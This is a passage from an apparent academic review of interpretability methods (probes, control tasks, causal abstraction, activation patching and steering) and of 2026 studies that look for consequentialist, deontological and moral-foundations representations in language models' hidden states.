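Low selectivity on a control task does not prove that the category is absent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Hidden states that make each word easy to identify also help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, concludes only that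 low selectivity leaves us unable to tell whether the probe relied on irrelevant features.

Assigning random labels to individual words would not expose the rule account's mistake, because the real label there went together with one particular word, and the control has to preserve that association. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to do this for a different confound. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Hidden states from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position, so that position still predicts the labels as well as before but nothing else does. All 50 of the main probes scored higher than their shuffled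 controls, on average by 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the trolley case, one would shuffle the "uses a person as a means" labels separately within the prompts that contain "kill" and within those that do not. A probe that detects only the word "kill" will do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Testing a probe for a specifically moral category also requires matched prompts about non-moral matters, such as prudence or manners.

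A further control is to train the probe on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper describes a similar result with BERT, another early language model. After all its weights were randomised, a simple probe on its hidden states still predicted better than chance whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. The randomised network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its hidden states still carried some information about which words were present. If a probe for "care" does as well on a randomised copy of a model as on the trained one, its accuracy is not evidence of what the model learned from its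 training.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Even a probe that passes all these controls shows only that a model encodes a category. To test whether the model computes its verdicts in the way an account describes, we need to intervene on both and compare the results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes this comparison exact, using a theory that *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops in full.

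They treat both the account and the network as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from those of other variables. In the rule account, the variables are the number of people saved, the number harmed, whether the act uses someone, and the verdict. In a network, they are the numbers in its hidden states and its output.

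An interchange intervention runs a causal model on one input, the base, while fixing a chosen variable at the value it would have on another input, the source. Activation patching is an interchange intervention on a network. The same operation on the rule account would use the push as the base and the diversion as the source. It would change "uses someone" from "yes" to "no" and then work out the verdict again.

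An alignment pairs each variable V of the account A with a part P of the network N. Write V(s) and P(s) for their values on source s. Then A is a causal abstraction of N under that alignment if

A(b; V ← V(s)) = N(b; P ← P(s)) for every base b and source s,

and likewise when one swaps several variables at once. That is, swapping a value in the account and swapping the corresponding part in the network must always give the same output. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses this criterion. Geiger and colleagues also state a more general one:

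τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network and H is the account, τ translates states of the network into states of the account, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the account. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the account with it. The two states must match in the account's intermediate variables as well as its output.

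Real networks rarely fit an account perfectly, so researchers report the proportion of swaps that give matching outputs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied the method to the language model Alpaca, calls this proportion interchange intervention accuracy.

We can compute this accuracy for the toy model by aligning the rule account's variable "uses someone" with the toy model's number for "kill". The two original descriptions allow four combinations of base and source, counting each description paired with itself, and the outputs match in all four, so the accuracy is 100%. All four descriptions allow 16 combinations. Every description has five people saved and one harmed, so after a swap the rule account's verdict depends only on whether the source describes using someone, and the toy model's only on whether the source contains "kill". The two verdicts agree for two of the four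 sources, so 8 of the 16 combinations match and the accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. The word account matches the toy model in all 16 combinations.

A perfect score means little if the prompts do not separate the account from its rivals. It may also leave open which part of the network represents which variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an account and a network can agree under corresponding interventions without showing this. A stricter relation, constructive abstraction, requires each variable of the account to have its own set of network variables, with no overlap. The claim that an ethical category *organises* a model's computation, rather than merely influencing it, needs something like this stricter relation.

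### How patching a direction can mislead

Networks seldom reserve particular neurons for particular variables. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of hidden states and swap only the part of the hidden state that lies along them. To patch from source s into base b along a direction v of length one, they compute

h′ = h_b + (v · h_s − v · h_b) v

Distributed alignment search is a common way to find v. It learns a rotation of the space's axes such that swapping values along one or a few of the new axes produces the outputs the account predicts.

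Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a search can succeed by creating a causal path that the model does not normally use. This requires a disconnected direction, along which the activations for the two prompts differ but which has no effect on anything later in the network. It also requires a dormant direction, which could change the output but along which the activations are the same for both prompts. Patching along the sum of these directions changes the activation along the dormant one because the prompts differ along the disconnected one.

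The toy model can be made to show this with one addition. Suppose it also stores a number m, which is 1 if the act uses someone as a means, and suppose nothing in the score depends on m. Let k be the number for "kill". Now take two acts that each save three people and harm one, in descriptions without "kill":

- Diverting has k = 0 and m = 0, and scores 3 − 1 = 2.
- Pushing has k = 0 and m = 1, and also scores 2.

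Patching either k or m alone from the push into the diversion changes nothing, because k is 0 in both cases and the score doesn't depend on m. But a patch along the direction halfway between k and m, (1/√2, 1/√2), adds ½ to both numbers. This lowers the score to 2 − 5 × ½ = −0.5 and changes the verdict on the diversion to "unacceptable". The toy model rates the push itself acceptable, even though this patch makes it look as if the model counts using people as a means against an action.

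Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, the right answer after "Anna and Tom met at the park, and Tom handed a ball to" is "Anna". They looked for a direction that carries information about the order of the names, first in one feed-forward layer and then in the hidden state that passes between layers. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, so a value above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

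| Part patched | Reduction in preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% |
| Direction found in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Direction found in the hidden state | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Patching the whole feed-forward layer slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction inside it greatly weakened that answer. Two real signals in the layer that normally cancel out could explain this. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because their results suggest that such pairs would have to exist in nearly every feed-forward layer between two components that communicate. The direction in the hidden state kept most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed, so they accept it as a faithful representation of the name order.

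Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that removing the disconnected part of a direction can make a good explanation look bad. They use a three-unit network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an example. On input x, the units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the third unit carries the signal. If the input is 1 and we patch in the third unit's value from a run on 5, the output becomes 5. If we remove the disconnected part of that unit's direction, the same patch raises the output to only 1.8, a fifth of the original increase. Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch in GPT-2's feed-forward layer made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find any structure. In the Alpaca study,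 they had seen accuracies of around 85%.

The three-unit example is a good reason not to rely on the removal test alone. The low accuracy is less decisive, because several components may share a signal. Makelov and colleagues note that three components that each shift half of the preference would together change the answer. Neither reply explains why patching the whole layer had the opposite effect. When a direction is labelled with an ethical term, it therefore makes sense to patch the whole component as well, and to check that the category affects the verdict in ordinary pairs of prompts. The second check is enough in the trolley example, because the push and the diversion score the same.

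### The non-linear representation dilemma

A rotation is a restrictive way to translate hidden states into the variables of an account, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible translation will do. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. The idea of the proof is roughly this:

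1. Different prompts produce different hidden states, so a hidden state identifies its prompt.
2. A sufficiently flexible mapping can therefore recover the value of any of the account's variables from the hidden state.
3. When we swap one of these values, the account determines what the output should now be.
4. For every possible output, there is some hidden state from which the rest of the network produces it.
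5. A sufficiently flexible mapping can translate the swapped values into such a hidden state.
6. So the account and the network give the same output after every swap.

Steps 1 and 4 are assumptions about the network. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable (as texts are), that the account's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, and that the network solves the task. Current language models are transformers, and Sutter and colleagues show that step 1 almost certainly holds for transformers before training, if one ignores rounding. Step 4 can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

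The rule account still does not fit the toy model exactly. Replacing a prompt's values with its own changes nothing, so an exact fit requires the account and the network to give the same verdict on every ordinary prompt, and they give different verdicts on the reworded push. The result undermines any attempt to choose between accounts that agree on all verdicts, such as a duty not to steal and the same duty rewritten as a ranking of outcomes. Consequentialising showed that verdicts cannot distinguish these two accounts, and interventions on the network, which were hoped to do so, also fail if the mappings are unrestricted.

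This problem has occurred in experiments. Sutter and colleagues used the same task of completing sentences with the right name, and an account with one internal variable for the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear mapping, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. The mapping had in effect learned to do the task itself. This was possible because such tests swap values between different prompts and do not check the model's ordinary answers.

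The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly if they allow only linear mappings, but the test is uninformative if they allow any mapping. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set a limit between these extremes.

### Restricting the mapping

One reply is to keep mappings linear unless there is a specific reason not to. The experiments give this some support. For the name task, linear mappings fit almost perfectly only once the model had finished training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot turn the intuition into a justification. Geiger and colleagues used a linear mapping to find a simple algorithm that direct comparison with neurons had missed. The network had to determine whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning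 that both pairs matched or neither did. By rotating its hidden states, they found that it computed whether each pair matched separately and then compared the results.

Even linear mappings can go wrong. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) made a language model, Pythia-1b, appear to follow an absurd grammatical rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They used a mapping that combined a rotation with a linear stretch of just two dimensions, and under it, swapping the subject's gender strongly affected whether the model preferred a singular or a plural verb. The model has no such rule, but the mapping had joined a direction that separates the sentences by gender to an unrelated direction that controls the verb. The trolley example with k and m has the same structure.

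They also proved that such a linear mapping exists whenever a network has one direction that clearly separates the inputs and another that controls the output, provided that the groups of inputs are compact enough. This is a problem for ethical labels, because a capable language model very likely has some direction that separates acts that use people from acts that do not, and some direction that makes "wrong" more probable. A linear mapping could then connect the two even if the model never uses the first to determine the second.

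Two checks help to expose such cases. In the first, researchers move hidden states within the space that the mapping picks out and record the outputs. For a feature the model uses, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, each prompt already lies in the region that produces its own output. But the masculine and feminine sentences all lay in the region where the output stays the same. The second check, ablation, removes the feature and measures the effect on accuracy. For two-digit addition, the mapping found a feature that seemed to carry the one from the units to the tens. Removing it from Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The small drop is strong evidence against the feature but not proof, because the model may have compensated for the loss.

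Geiger and colleagues answer the dilemma differently. They accept that a network implements any algorithm that some mapping connects it to, because the mapping lets a researcher control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation is explanatory. We usually want an explanation to help us predict what a system will do in cases that nobody has examined. A mapping that is "sufficiently foreign to the way the system itself works" is unlikely to do so. The non-linear mappings of 2025 failed in this way, with low accuracy when the test sentences contained names that had not occurred in training.

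Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, provide positive evidence. They used a model's internal activity to predict whether its answers would be correct on tasks that included symbol manipulation, factual recall and following instructions. On unfamiliar types of input, features with an established causal role predicted correctness better than features chosen without regard to causal role. Moral verdicts have no agreed answer key, so a similar study of them would predict the verdict itself rather than its correctness.

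Prediction also explains why rival accounts must be compared at equal complexity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is a perfect but useless interpretation of itself. The complexity of an account must include its mapping, because when a short rule has an elaborate mapping, all its success may come from the mapping. There is no agreed measure of this total complexity. But a researcher can avoid much of the problem by giving each account the same kind of mapping and the same training prompts, then keeping the mappings fixed for the test.

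One could test the rule against using people by learning a mapping from the rule to the model's internal states on trolley cases, then trying that mapping on a case where a doctor deceives one patient to benefit others. The wording of the cases would vary independently of the act. One would also learn the same kind of mapping for a rival account based on violent words. If swapping the value of "uses a person" still changed the verdicts as predicted, and swapping the value of "violent word" did not, the ethical category would be the better explanation.

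## Tests for consequentialist and deontological representations

In 2026, several research groups looked for consequentialism and deontology in models' hidden states. Most of them trained probes or extracted directions from examples labelled with the names of the theories or similar terms. The conclusions such a probe can support depend on what its labels record. In one study, a "utilitarian" label marks the more pleasant of two situations, while in another it marks writing that a second language model classified as sounding utilitarian.

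### Labels from a benchmark

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, asked whether models distinguish between ethical theories or reduce them all to one scale from good to bad. They took their labels from ETHICS (Hendrycks et al., 2021), a collection of more than 130,000 short scenarios in five subsets. The prompts never named a theory, but each subset had its own question, and the model always had to answer A or B.

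| Subset | Question | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Should this scenario occur? | Whether an excuse is reasonable |
| Utilitarianism | Which is preferable? | Whether A or B is the more pleasant situation |
| Virtue | Does this behaviour reflect this trait? | Whether a word for a trait fits the behaviour |
| Justice | Is this scenario just? | Whether the treatment is fair |
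| Commonsense | Is this morally acceptable? | Whether the act is acceptable |

Xu and colleagues studied six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each subset and each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the label from the hidden state at the last token. In Llama-3.3-70B, the best probes reached about 95% accuracy for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism. They then tested each probe on the other subsets. The deontology probe was right on 67% of the virtue prompts, but the commonsense probe was right on only 51% of the justice prompts, about as good as guessing. Xu and colleagues argue that if the model had only one scale of good and bad, every probe would transfer about equally well.

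That doesn't follow for these labels. A scale of good and bad would not predict the virtue labels, because a cruel act fits the word "cruel". It would not directly predict the utilitarian labels either, because the researchers assigned the pleasant situation to A or B at random. Even the 67% is hard to interpret. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) used a sample of the virtue subset in which the trait did not fit in 88% of cases. If the proportions were similar here, a probe that always answered "no" would have scored above 67%. The failure to transfer from commonsense to justice is better evidence against a single scale, since both labels concern something like acceptability, but those prompts also differ in wording and length.

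A more basic problem is that none of these labels separates a utilitarian from a deontologist. Both can agree that a picnic is more pleasant than a visit to the dentist, and that having already walked the dog is a good excuse for not walking it now. A probe that predicts the labels shows that the model encodes what people find pleasant or which excuses they accept, and nearly everyone draws on such facts, including utilitarians and deontologists.

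Xu and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between the deontology and utilitarianism probes goes with unstable answers. Write p_d and p_u for the probabilities that the two probes assign. The conflict score is

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u), where c = 2|p − 0.5| measures a probe's confidence.

The score is high only if the probes disagree and both are confident. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a score of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The researchers chose prompts with high and low scores and had each model answer every prompt ten times. They measured the entropy of the ten answers, which is 0 if all are the same and 1 if they split evenly between A and B. The conflict score correlated with entropy at 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B, so it accounts for roughly 8 to 13% of the variation in entropy.

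They later ran three checks that weaken these results considerably. When they reworded scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the old and new versions correlated only weakly. When they steered the models along the probes' directions, the models' preference for option A or option B shifted, but their ethical accuracy did not improve. A preliminary analysis also suggested that ambiguous or complicated scenarios may raise both the conflict score and the entropy even when the theories don't compete.

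The steering result suggests a simpler explanation of the probes' results. Every prompt asked for a letter, so a probe could do well by detecting which letter the model was about to give. The probes in the conflict test came from a layer 90% of the way through the network, close to the output. Two probes that detected the coming letter in slightly different ways would disagree most often when the model gave the possible answers similar probabilities, which would produce the correlation with entropy. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but they conclude that the probes may have picked up the structure of the task rather than its ethical content.

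The study therefore supports encoding only in the weak sense that the hidden states contain information about the labels, as long as the scenarios keep the benchmark's wording. Its one test of whether the model uses this information was negative. The uneven transfer is little evidence of how the model organises the information, because each of the five subsets is built around a different question.

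### Labels from another language model

Huang and colleagues instead labelled the models' own writing. They gave 1,200 scenarios from three collections to GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and asked each model to reason in four steps before judging. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided 100 points for each step among five theories: Kantian deontology, act utilitarianism, Aristotelian virtue ethics, and two theories that base morality on agreement (contractualism and contractarianism). The theory with the most points in a step counted as dominant. The dominant theory changed from one step to the next in 55 to 58% of cases, and only 16 to 18% of the texts kept the same one throughout.

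Huang and colleagues take this as evidence of systematic deliberation with several frameworks, but the measure can't distinguish such deliberation from small changes in emphasis. The leading theory typically received about 35 points. If one step scores 35 for deontology and 30 for utilitarianism, and the next reverses those scores, the measure records a complete switch even though each score changed by only five points. GPT-OSS-120B also had to assign all 100 points, so its scores could not show that a step contained no ethical theory.

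The prompt may have produced part of the pattern. Utilitarianism led at the third step in all three models. Huang and colleagues say they kept words such as "consequences" out of the instructions, but the template in their appendix illustrates the third step with "Evaluate consequences and harms".

They compared the labels with those of three human annotators and found an average cosine similarity of 0.859, where 1 means identical proportions. Two splits of 100 points can be this similar even when one of them is uninformative. For example, if GPT-OSS-120B gives a step 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 points, an annotator who gives every theory 20 points would have a similarity of 0.89. Without knowing the average similarity for an even split, we cannot conclude much from 0.859 about whether people and the model agree.

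Next, they trained linear probes on Llama and Qwen to predict the five shares from the hidden state at the end of each step. They measured the error as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σₖ yₖ log(yₖ / ŷₖ),

where yₖ is the share that GPT-OSS-120B gave to theory k and ŷₖ is the probe's prediction. It is zero for a perfect prediction. The best layers gave 0.123 in Llama and 0.137 in Qwen. A baseline that relied only on the position of the step gave 0.159 and 0.165, so the probes reduced the error by 22.2% and 16.8%. Many other layers did nearly as well.

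The hidden states contain some information about how GPT-OSS-120B would label the text that the model has just written. This is expected, because the model needs information about the text so far in order to continue it. It is weak evidence that the model distinguishes the five theories, because the labels describe the text in terms of those theories and the probe can only produce outputs in the same terms. If a model distinguished sentences about harm to a particular person from sentences about what people in general should do, a probe trained on these labels would convert that distinction into points for utilitarianism and deontology.

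Huang and colleagues also tried steering, using a direction that separates texts that keep one dominant theory from texts that switch. Before steering, texts that kept one theory reached the benchmark's answer slightly more often than those that switched. Steering widened this gap from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen but removed it in Llama, where it went from 1.3 to −0.2. The steered models ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, which may account for part of either change. These results don't support the claim that the models use the encoded information when they judge.

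A larger behavioural difference appeared when the researchers challenged 40 of Llama's and Qwen's judgements, each with three kinds of argument. When the argument reframed the case in terms of consequences, the models changed or modified 16 of the 20 judgements whose reasoning had switched between ethical theories, but only 8 of the other 20. This may be because reasoning switches theories more often in harder cases, where models are also easier to persuade.

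### Questions about rules and questions about outcomes

Labels are more reliable when the experimenter sets them. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) labels each prompt by the wording of its question. Each scenario came with a question that mentioned either a rule ("Given the social rule that …, is this action acceptable?") or outcomes ("Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved, is this action acceptable?"). Shi crossed this framing with the benchmark's own judgement, permissive or prohibitive, which gave four groups of 180 training prompts each. Because the groups are equal in size, framing and judgement are uncorrelated in the data.

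Shi used these prompts to extract two directions in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, the position of a hidden state along the first direction correlated at 0.90 with the framing and 0.03 with the judgement. Its position along the second correlated at 0.86 with the judgement and 0.02 with the framing. The figures for Mistral and Llama were similar.

This counts against the idea that the models merely treat a question about rules as a stricter question. But much of the independence comes from the balanced design, because anything that detects the framing accurately will be nearly uncorrelated with the judgement, even a program that looks for the word "outcomes". To test whether the direction captures more than specific words, Shi wrote 32 new questions, half moral and half legal, with phrasings not used in training.

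| Method | Correct on benchmark prompts | Correct on new phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 100% | 59% |
| Single-word statistics | 100% | 50% |
| Word-pair statistics | 100% | 44% |
| Hand-written keyword list | 88% | 75% |

The probe got 19 of the 32 items right, three more than the single-word statistics. Random guessing would get at least 19 right about one time in five, so this result gives little reason to think that the probe generalises at all. A further test, in which Shi held out each source of scenarios in turn and trained on the rest, also raises doubts about generalisation. Accuracy on the held-out source was between 90 and 100% for three sources but 52% for the deontology subset of ETHICS, where both kinds of question begin with nearly the same words.

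The steering results initially suggest that the models use the framing direction. Shi measured the verdict as the log-odds of an approving word over a disapproving one. Adding the direction at a strength of 60 raised the log-odds by 2.0 on rule-framed permissive prompts, multiplying the odds of approval by more than seven, and by 2.9 on rule-framed prohibitive ones. Subtracting it lowered the log-odds by 0.6 and 1.4 on the corresponding consequence-framed prompts. Three of these four changes were larger than their standard deviation across prompts (a Cohen's d above 1.0). At a lower strength, the direction had more than twice the effect of random directions.

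All four results fit a direction that raises approval when added and lowers it when subtracted, and Shi reports elsewhere that adding it raised approval in all four groups. But for the same direction, layer and strength, a sweep over layers shows a change of −1.1 on rule-framed permissive prompts, where the main result is +2.0. If the sweep is right, the effect does depend on the framing, but the main result has the wrong sign. The size of d matters little until it is clear which figure is correct.

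Shi's best evidence for an effect specific to framing comes from ten pairs of questions in which the rule and the outcomes favour opposite answers. In one, a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it, a child and a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list. Steering raised accuracy on the rule-framed versions from four out of ten to seven, and changed none of the answers to the consequence-framed versions. Shi infers that the direction does not simply push towards approval. But Shi also suggests that the models were too confident about the consequence-framed versions for steering to change their answers. If so, a general push towards approval could produce the same pattern.

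Removing the direction had almost no selective effect on the verdicts. But rewriting the question from one framing to the other moved them about as much as steering did, so the wording clearly affects them. The model may carry the same information in several places, as Shi suggests, or the wording may affect the verdict through a different mechanism. On neutral prompts, which mention neither rules nor outcomes, a model's position along the direction did not predict which style of reasoning it chose (a correlation of −0.06). The unfinished sentence about stealing medicine has no such framing either, so this result is more relevant to it.

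Shi writes that a model that separates the two conditions has "distinguished two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory". The evidence supports the claim that the model encodes this distinction. It is still unclear whether the model uses the direction to reach its verdicts, since the direction can change them but removing it had no detectable effect.

### Branch points between theories

Of these studies, the one that comes closest to a claim about organisation is Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*. They looked for places in the network where the processing of utilitarian and deontological considerations first runs together and then separates. Their method has four steps:

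1. For each attention head, train probes to predict the ETHICS labels for deontology and utilitarianism, and keep the heads that predict both well.
2. In each layer, select the neurons whose input weights align with the output vector for the first token of "deontology", and separately those that align with "utilitarianism".
3. Call a layer a branch point if it contains at least one of the shared heads and its two sets of neurons differ.
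4. To favour one theory, recompute the neurons that belong only to the other theory as if the shared heads had sent nothing.

The researchers tested the fourth step, which they call gating, on 495 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The model had to give a verdict and then a one-sentence explanation beginning with "From a" and the name of a theory. They measured the probability of "utilitarianism" as a share of the combined probability of the two theories' names.

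| Model | No gating | Deontology gated | Utilitarianism gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62.5% | 83.5% | 19.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 80.9% | 61.0% | 15.5% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 58.1% | 89.1% | 15.8% |

Five of the six changes are in the intended direction, most by a wide margin. The exception is in Vicuna, where gating deontology made the model less likely to name utilitarianism. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a milder response, but the change is in the wrong direction.

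For finer control, they extracted a utilitarian direction u and a deontological direction d at each branch point and changed the hidden state to an h′ that satisfies

(d − u) · h′ = log(α_D / α_U),

where α_U and α_D are the requested weights of the two theories and add up to 1. A request for 70% utilitarianism makes the projection onto u exceed the projection onto d by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The equation guarantees this ratio only inside the model, and whether the text follows is an empirical matter. In Llama it did. The measured share stayed within five percentage points of the request at all eleven settings.

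Gating these neurons gives impressive control over the model's wording. But the neurons were candidates for gating because of their link to the words "deontology" and "utilitarianism", and success is measured by the probability of those same words. The same result could occur if the selected neurons mostly affected which term the model writes.

Two further tests bear on that possibility. In the first, human annotators read 100 sentences from Llama and 100 from Vicuna, and judged that the justification matched the named theory in 81% and 85% of cases respectively. But a model that has just written "From a utilitarianism perspective" will tend to give a utilitarian justification, whatever made it choose that word. In the second test, Llama chose between two general principles, labelled A (never violate rights) and B (maximise welfare). Its choices followed the requested weights closely, so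 the control extends beyond the names of the two theories. It may not extend beyond the letters, because the directions of Xu and colleagues shifted the preference between A and B. Swapping the letters would test this.

Yuan and colleagues counted a layer as a "branch point" if its two sets of neurons were not identical, and in Llama every layer from 7 to 31 qualified. This criterion is much weaker than the term, which suggests a common path that forks into a utilitarian and a deontological one. The shared heads predict what is pleasant and which excuses are reasonable. The same procedure also steered Llama between utilitarianism and justice, which suggests that it is a general method for favouring one term over another. Testing it on a pair of terms from outside ethics would help to show whether this is so.

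### Steering towards some theory or other

A stricter test is whether steering a model towards a theory makes it give that theory's reasons, and more of them than steering it towards the rival theory does. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, ran this test on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built a Kantian direction by subtracting the hidden states under a neutral instruction from those under an instruction to apply Kantian deontology, and built a utilitarian direction the same way. Another language model then scored each response from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory, with no credit for merely naming the theory.

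Instructing the models in words worked well, raising the requested theory's score and lowering the other's, and the two changes differed by 0.75 to 1 point. Steering did not work, because the Kantian and utilitarian directions moved both scores in much the same way. At the higher strength, their effects on either score differed by at most a few hundredths of a point. The two directions produced the same response word for word between a twentieth and a third of the time, depending on the model.

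The geometry explains why. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part plus or minus a difference:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d.

Here d accounted for only 5 to 8% of each vector's squared length, so the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.84 to 0.90. The shared part s resembled the change produced by a general instruction to apply some ethical framework. Directions for virtue ethics and two contract theories also contained nearly the same component. A direction labelled "Kantian" therefore mostly represents "apply an ethical theory", because that is most of what changed between the two instructions.

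Steering can separate two styles that share less than the two theories do. Directions for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built in the same way, each moved the responses towards their own tone. For the theories, Xu and Sun also steered along d alone. At its ordinary length, d had about 10% of the effect of a written instruction, no more than a random direction of the same length as the full framework vectors. Stronger steering along d reached between 25% and 40% of the instruction's effect before the quality of the text suffered.

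In an experiment that bears on where the theory is represented, they replaced the hidden state at the last token of a neutral prompt, at every layer, with the one produced there by the Kantian or utilitarian instruction. The model then gave the same next-word probabilities as under the instruction, but its full response showed at most a tenth of the instruction's effect. Evidently the model keeps attending to the instruction's words as it writes, so a probe or direction taken from the last token misses most of the instruction's effect.

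These results do not necessarily contradict the success of Yuan and colleagues, because one study measured the name of a theory and the other measured its application. Xu and Sun also did not test gating, and they used newer models. Their evidence is limited because the main comparison rests on 8 situations, with 24 more for one configuration, and a second scoring model agreed only weakly with the first about Kantian reasoning, although it led to the same conclusions.

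### Writing like a utilitarian and deciding like one

A model can write like a utilitarian without deciding moral cases like one, just as a philosophy student can write a competent utilitarian essay on a case and decide the case on other grounds. A model represents a style of moral talk if it has information that helps predict which words and arguments come next, whereas reasoning by a theory means computing the verdict from the facts the theory counts as relevant, weighed as the theory prescribes.

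Controlling which theory a model names can leave its verdict unchanged. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the model wrote its verdict before it named a theory, so the name cannot have influenced the verdict. Gating was active while the model wrote the verdict and could have changed it, but the published results concern the choice of theory. Yuan and colleagues say that their decision points are not where the model decides between right and wrong. Xu and Sun also scored only the reasons in the text. Shi measured verdicts, but the direction in that study tracked the wording of a question.

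By contrast, reasoning that a model writes before its verdict can influence that verdict. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues varied whether six OpenAI models reasoned step by step and whether they had to keep to one ethical theory.

| | Free choice of theory | One prescribed theory |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free-form answer | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning raised agreement with the benchmarks' labels by 7 points, but only when the models could choose their own terms. So instructing a model to use a theory affects its final judgement.

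Huang and colleagues conclude that models benefit from combining theories. But the table is also consistent with a model that ordinarily uses no theory and does worse when made to use one. The right-hand column averages over all five theories, including contractarianism, on which morality consists of rules that self-interested bargainers would accept. One of the benchmarks contains cases like refusing to be a friend's bridesmaid, and contractarianism, applied correctly, may well disagree with what most people say about them. Lower agreement could then be a sign that the model followed its instruction.

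Showing that steering makes a model decide like a consequentialist would require measuring which features of a case affect its verdicts. In the medicine case, suppose a model's approval score for the theft is 0.15 when the medicine would save the child and −0.25 when it is useless, a difference of 0.40. A direction that only makes the model more lenient might raise the scores to 0.35 and −0.05, leaving the difference unchanged. A direction that makes the verdict depend more on outcomes should widen the difference, for instance to 0.80 with scores of 0.45 and −0.35, even though approval of the useless theft falls. It should also shrink the gap in approval between stealing and buying when both leave everyone equally well off. Both effects could appear even if the model never mentioned utility. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

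## Tests for moral foundations inside models

Language models learn from what people write, so a theory of how people make moral judgements may describe the models' judgements better than a theory of how people should make them. Two studies in 2026 looked for the categories of Moral Foundations Theory in models' hidden states. Both distinguished the foundations there, but neither found them arranged as the theory predicts or tested whether a different division of morality would have fit the hidden states just as well.

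### What the theory predicts

Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025), in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, list four assumptions behind moral foundations theory. These are that moral judgements come mainly from quick intuitions, that evolution provides the initial intuitions, that culture modifies them, and that the resulting moral concerns cannot be reduced to a single one. Language models have no evolved intuitions, so the last assumption, pluralism, is the easiest to test on them.

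Moral foundations theory predicts two groups of foundations. The "individualising" foundations (care, fairness and, in some versions, liberty) protect individuals, and the "binding" foundations (loyalty, authority and sanctity) hold groups together. People who give weight to one binding foundation should tend to give weight to the others. The theory uses this grouping to explain political differences, since conservatives endorse the binding foundations more than liberals do.

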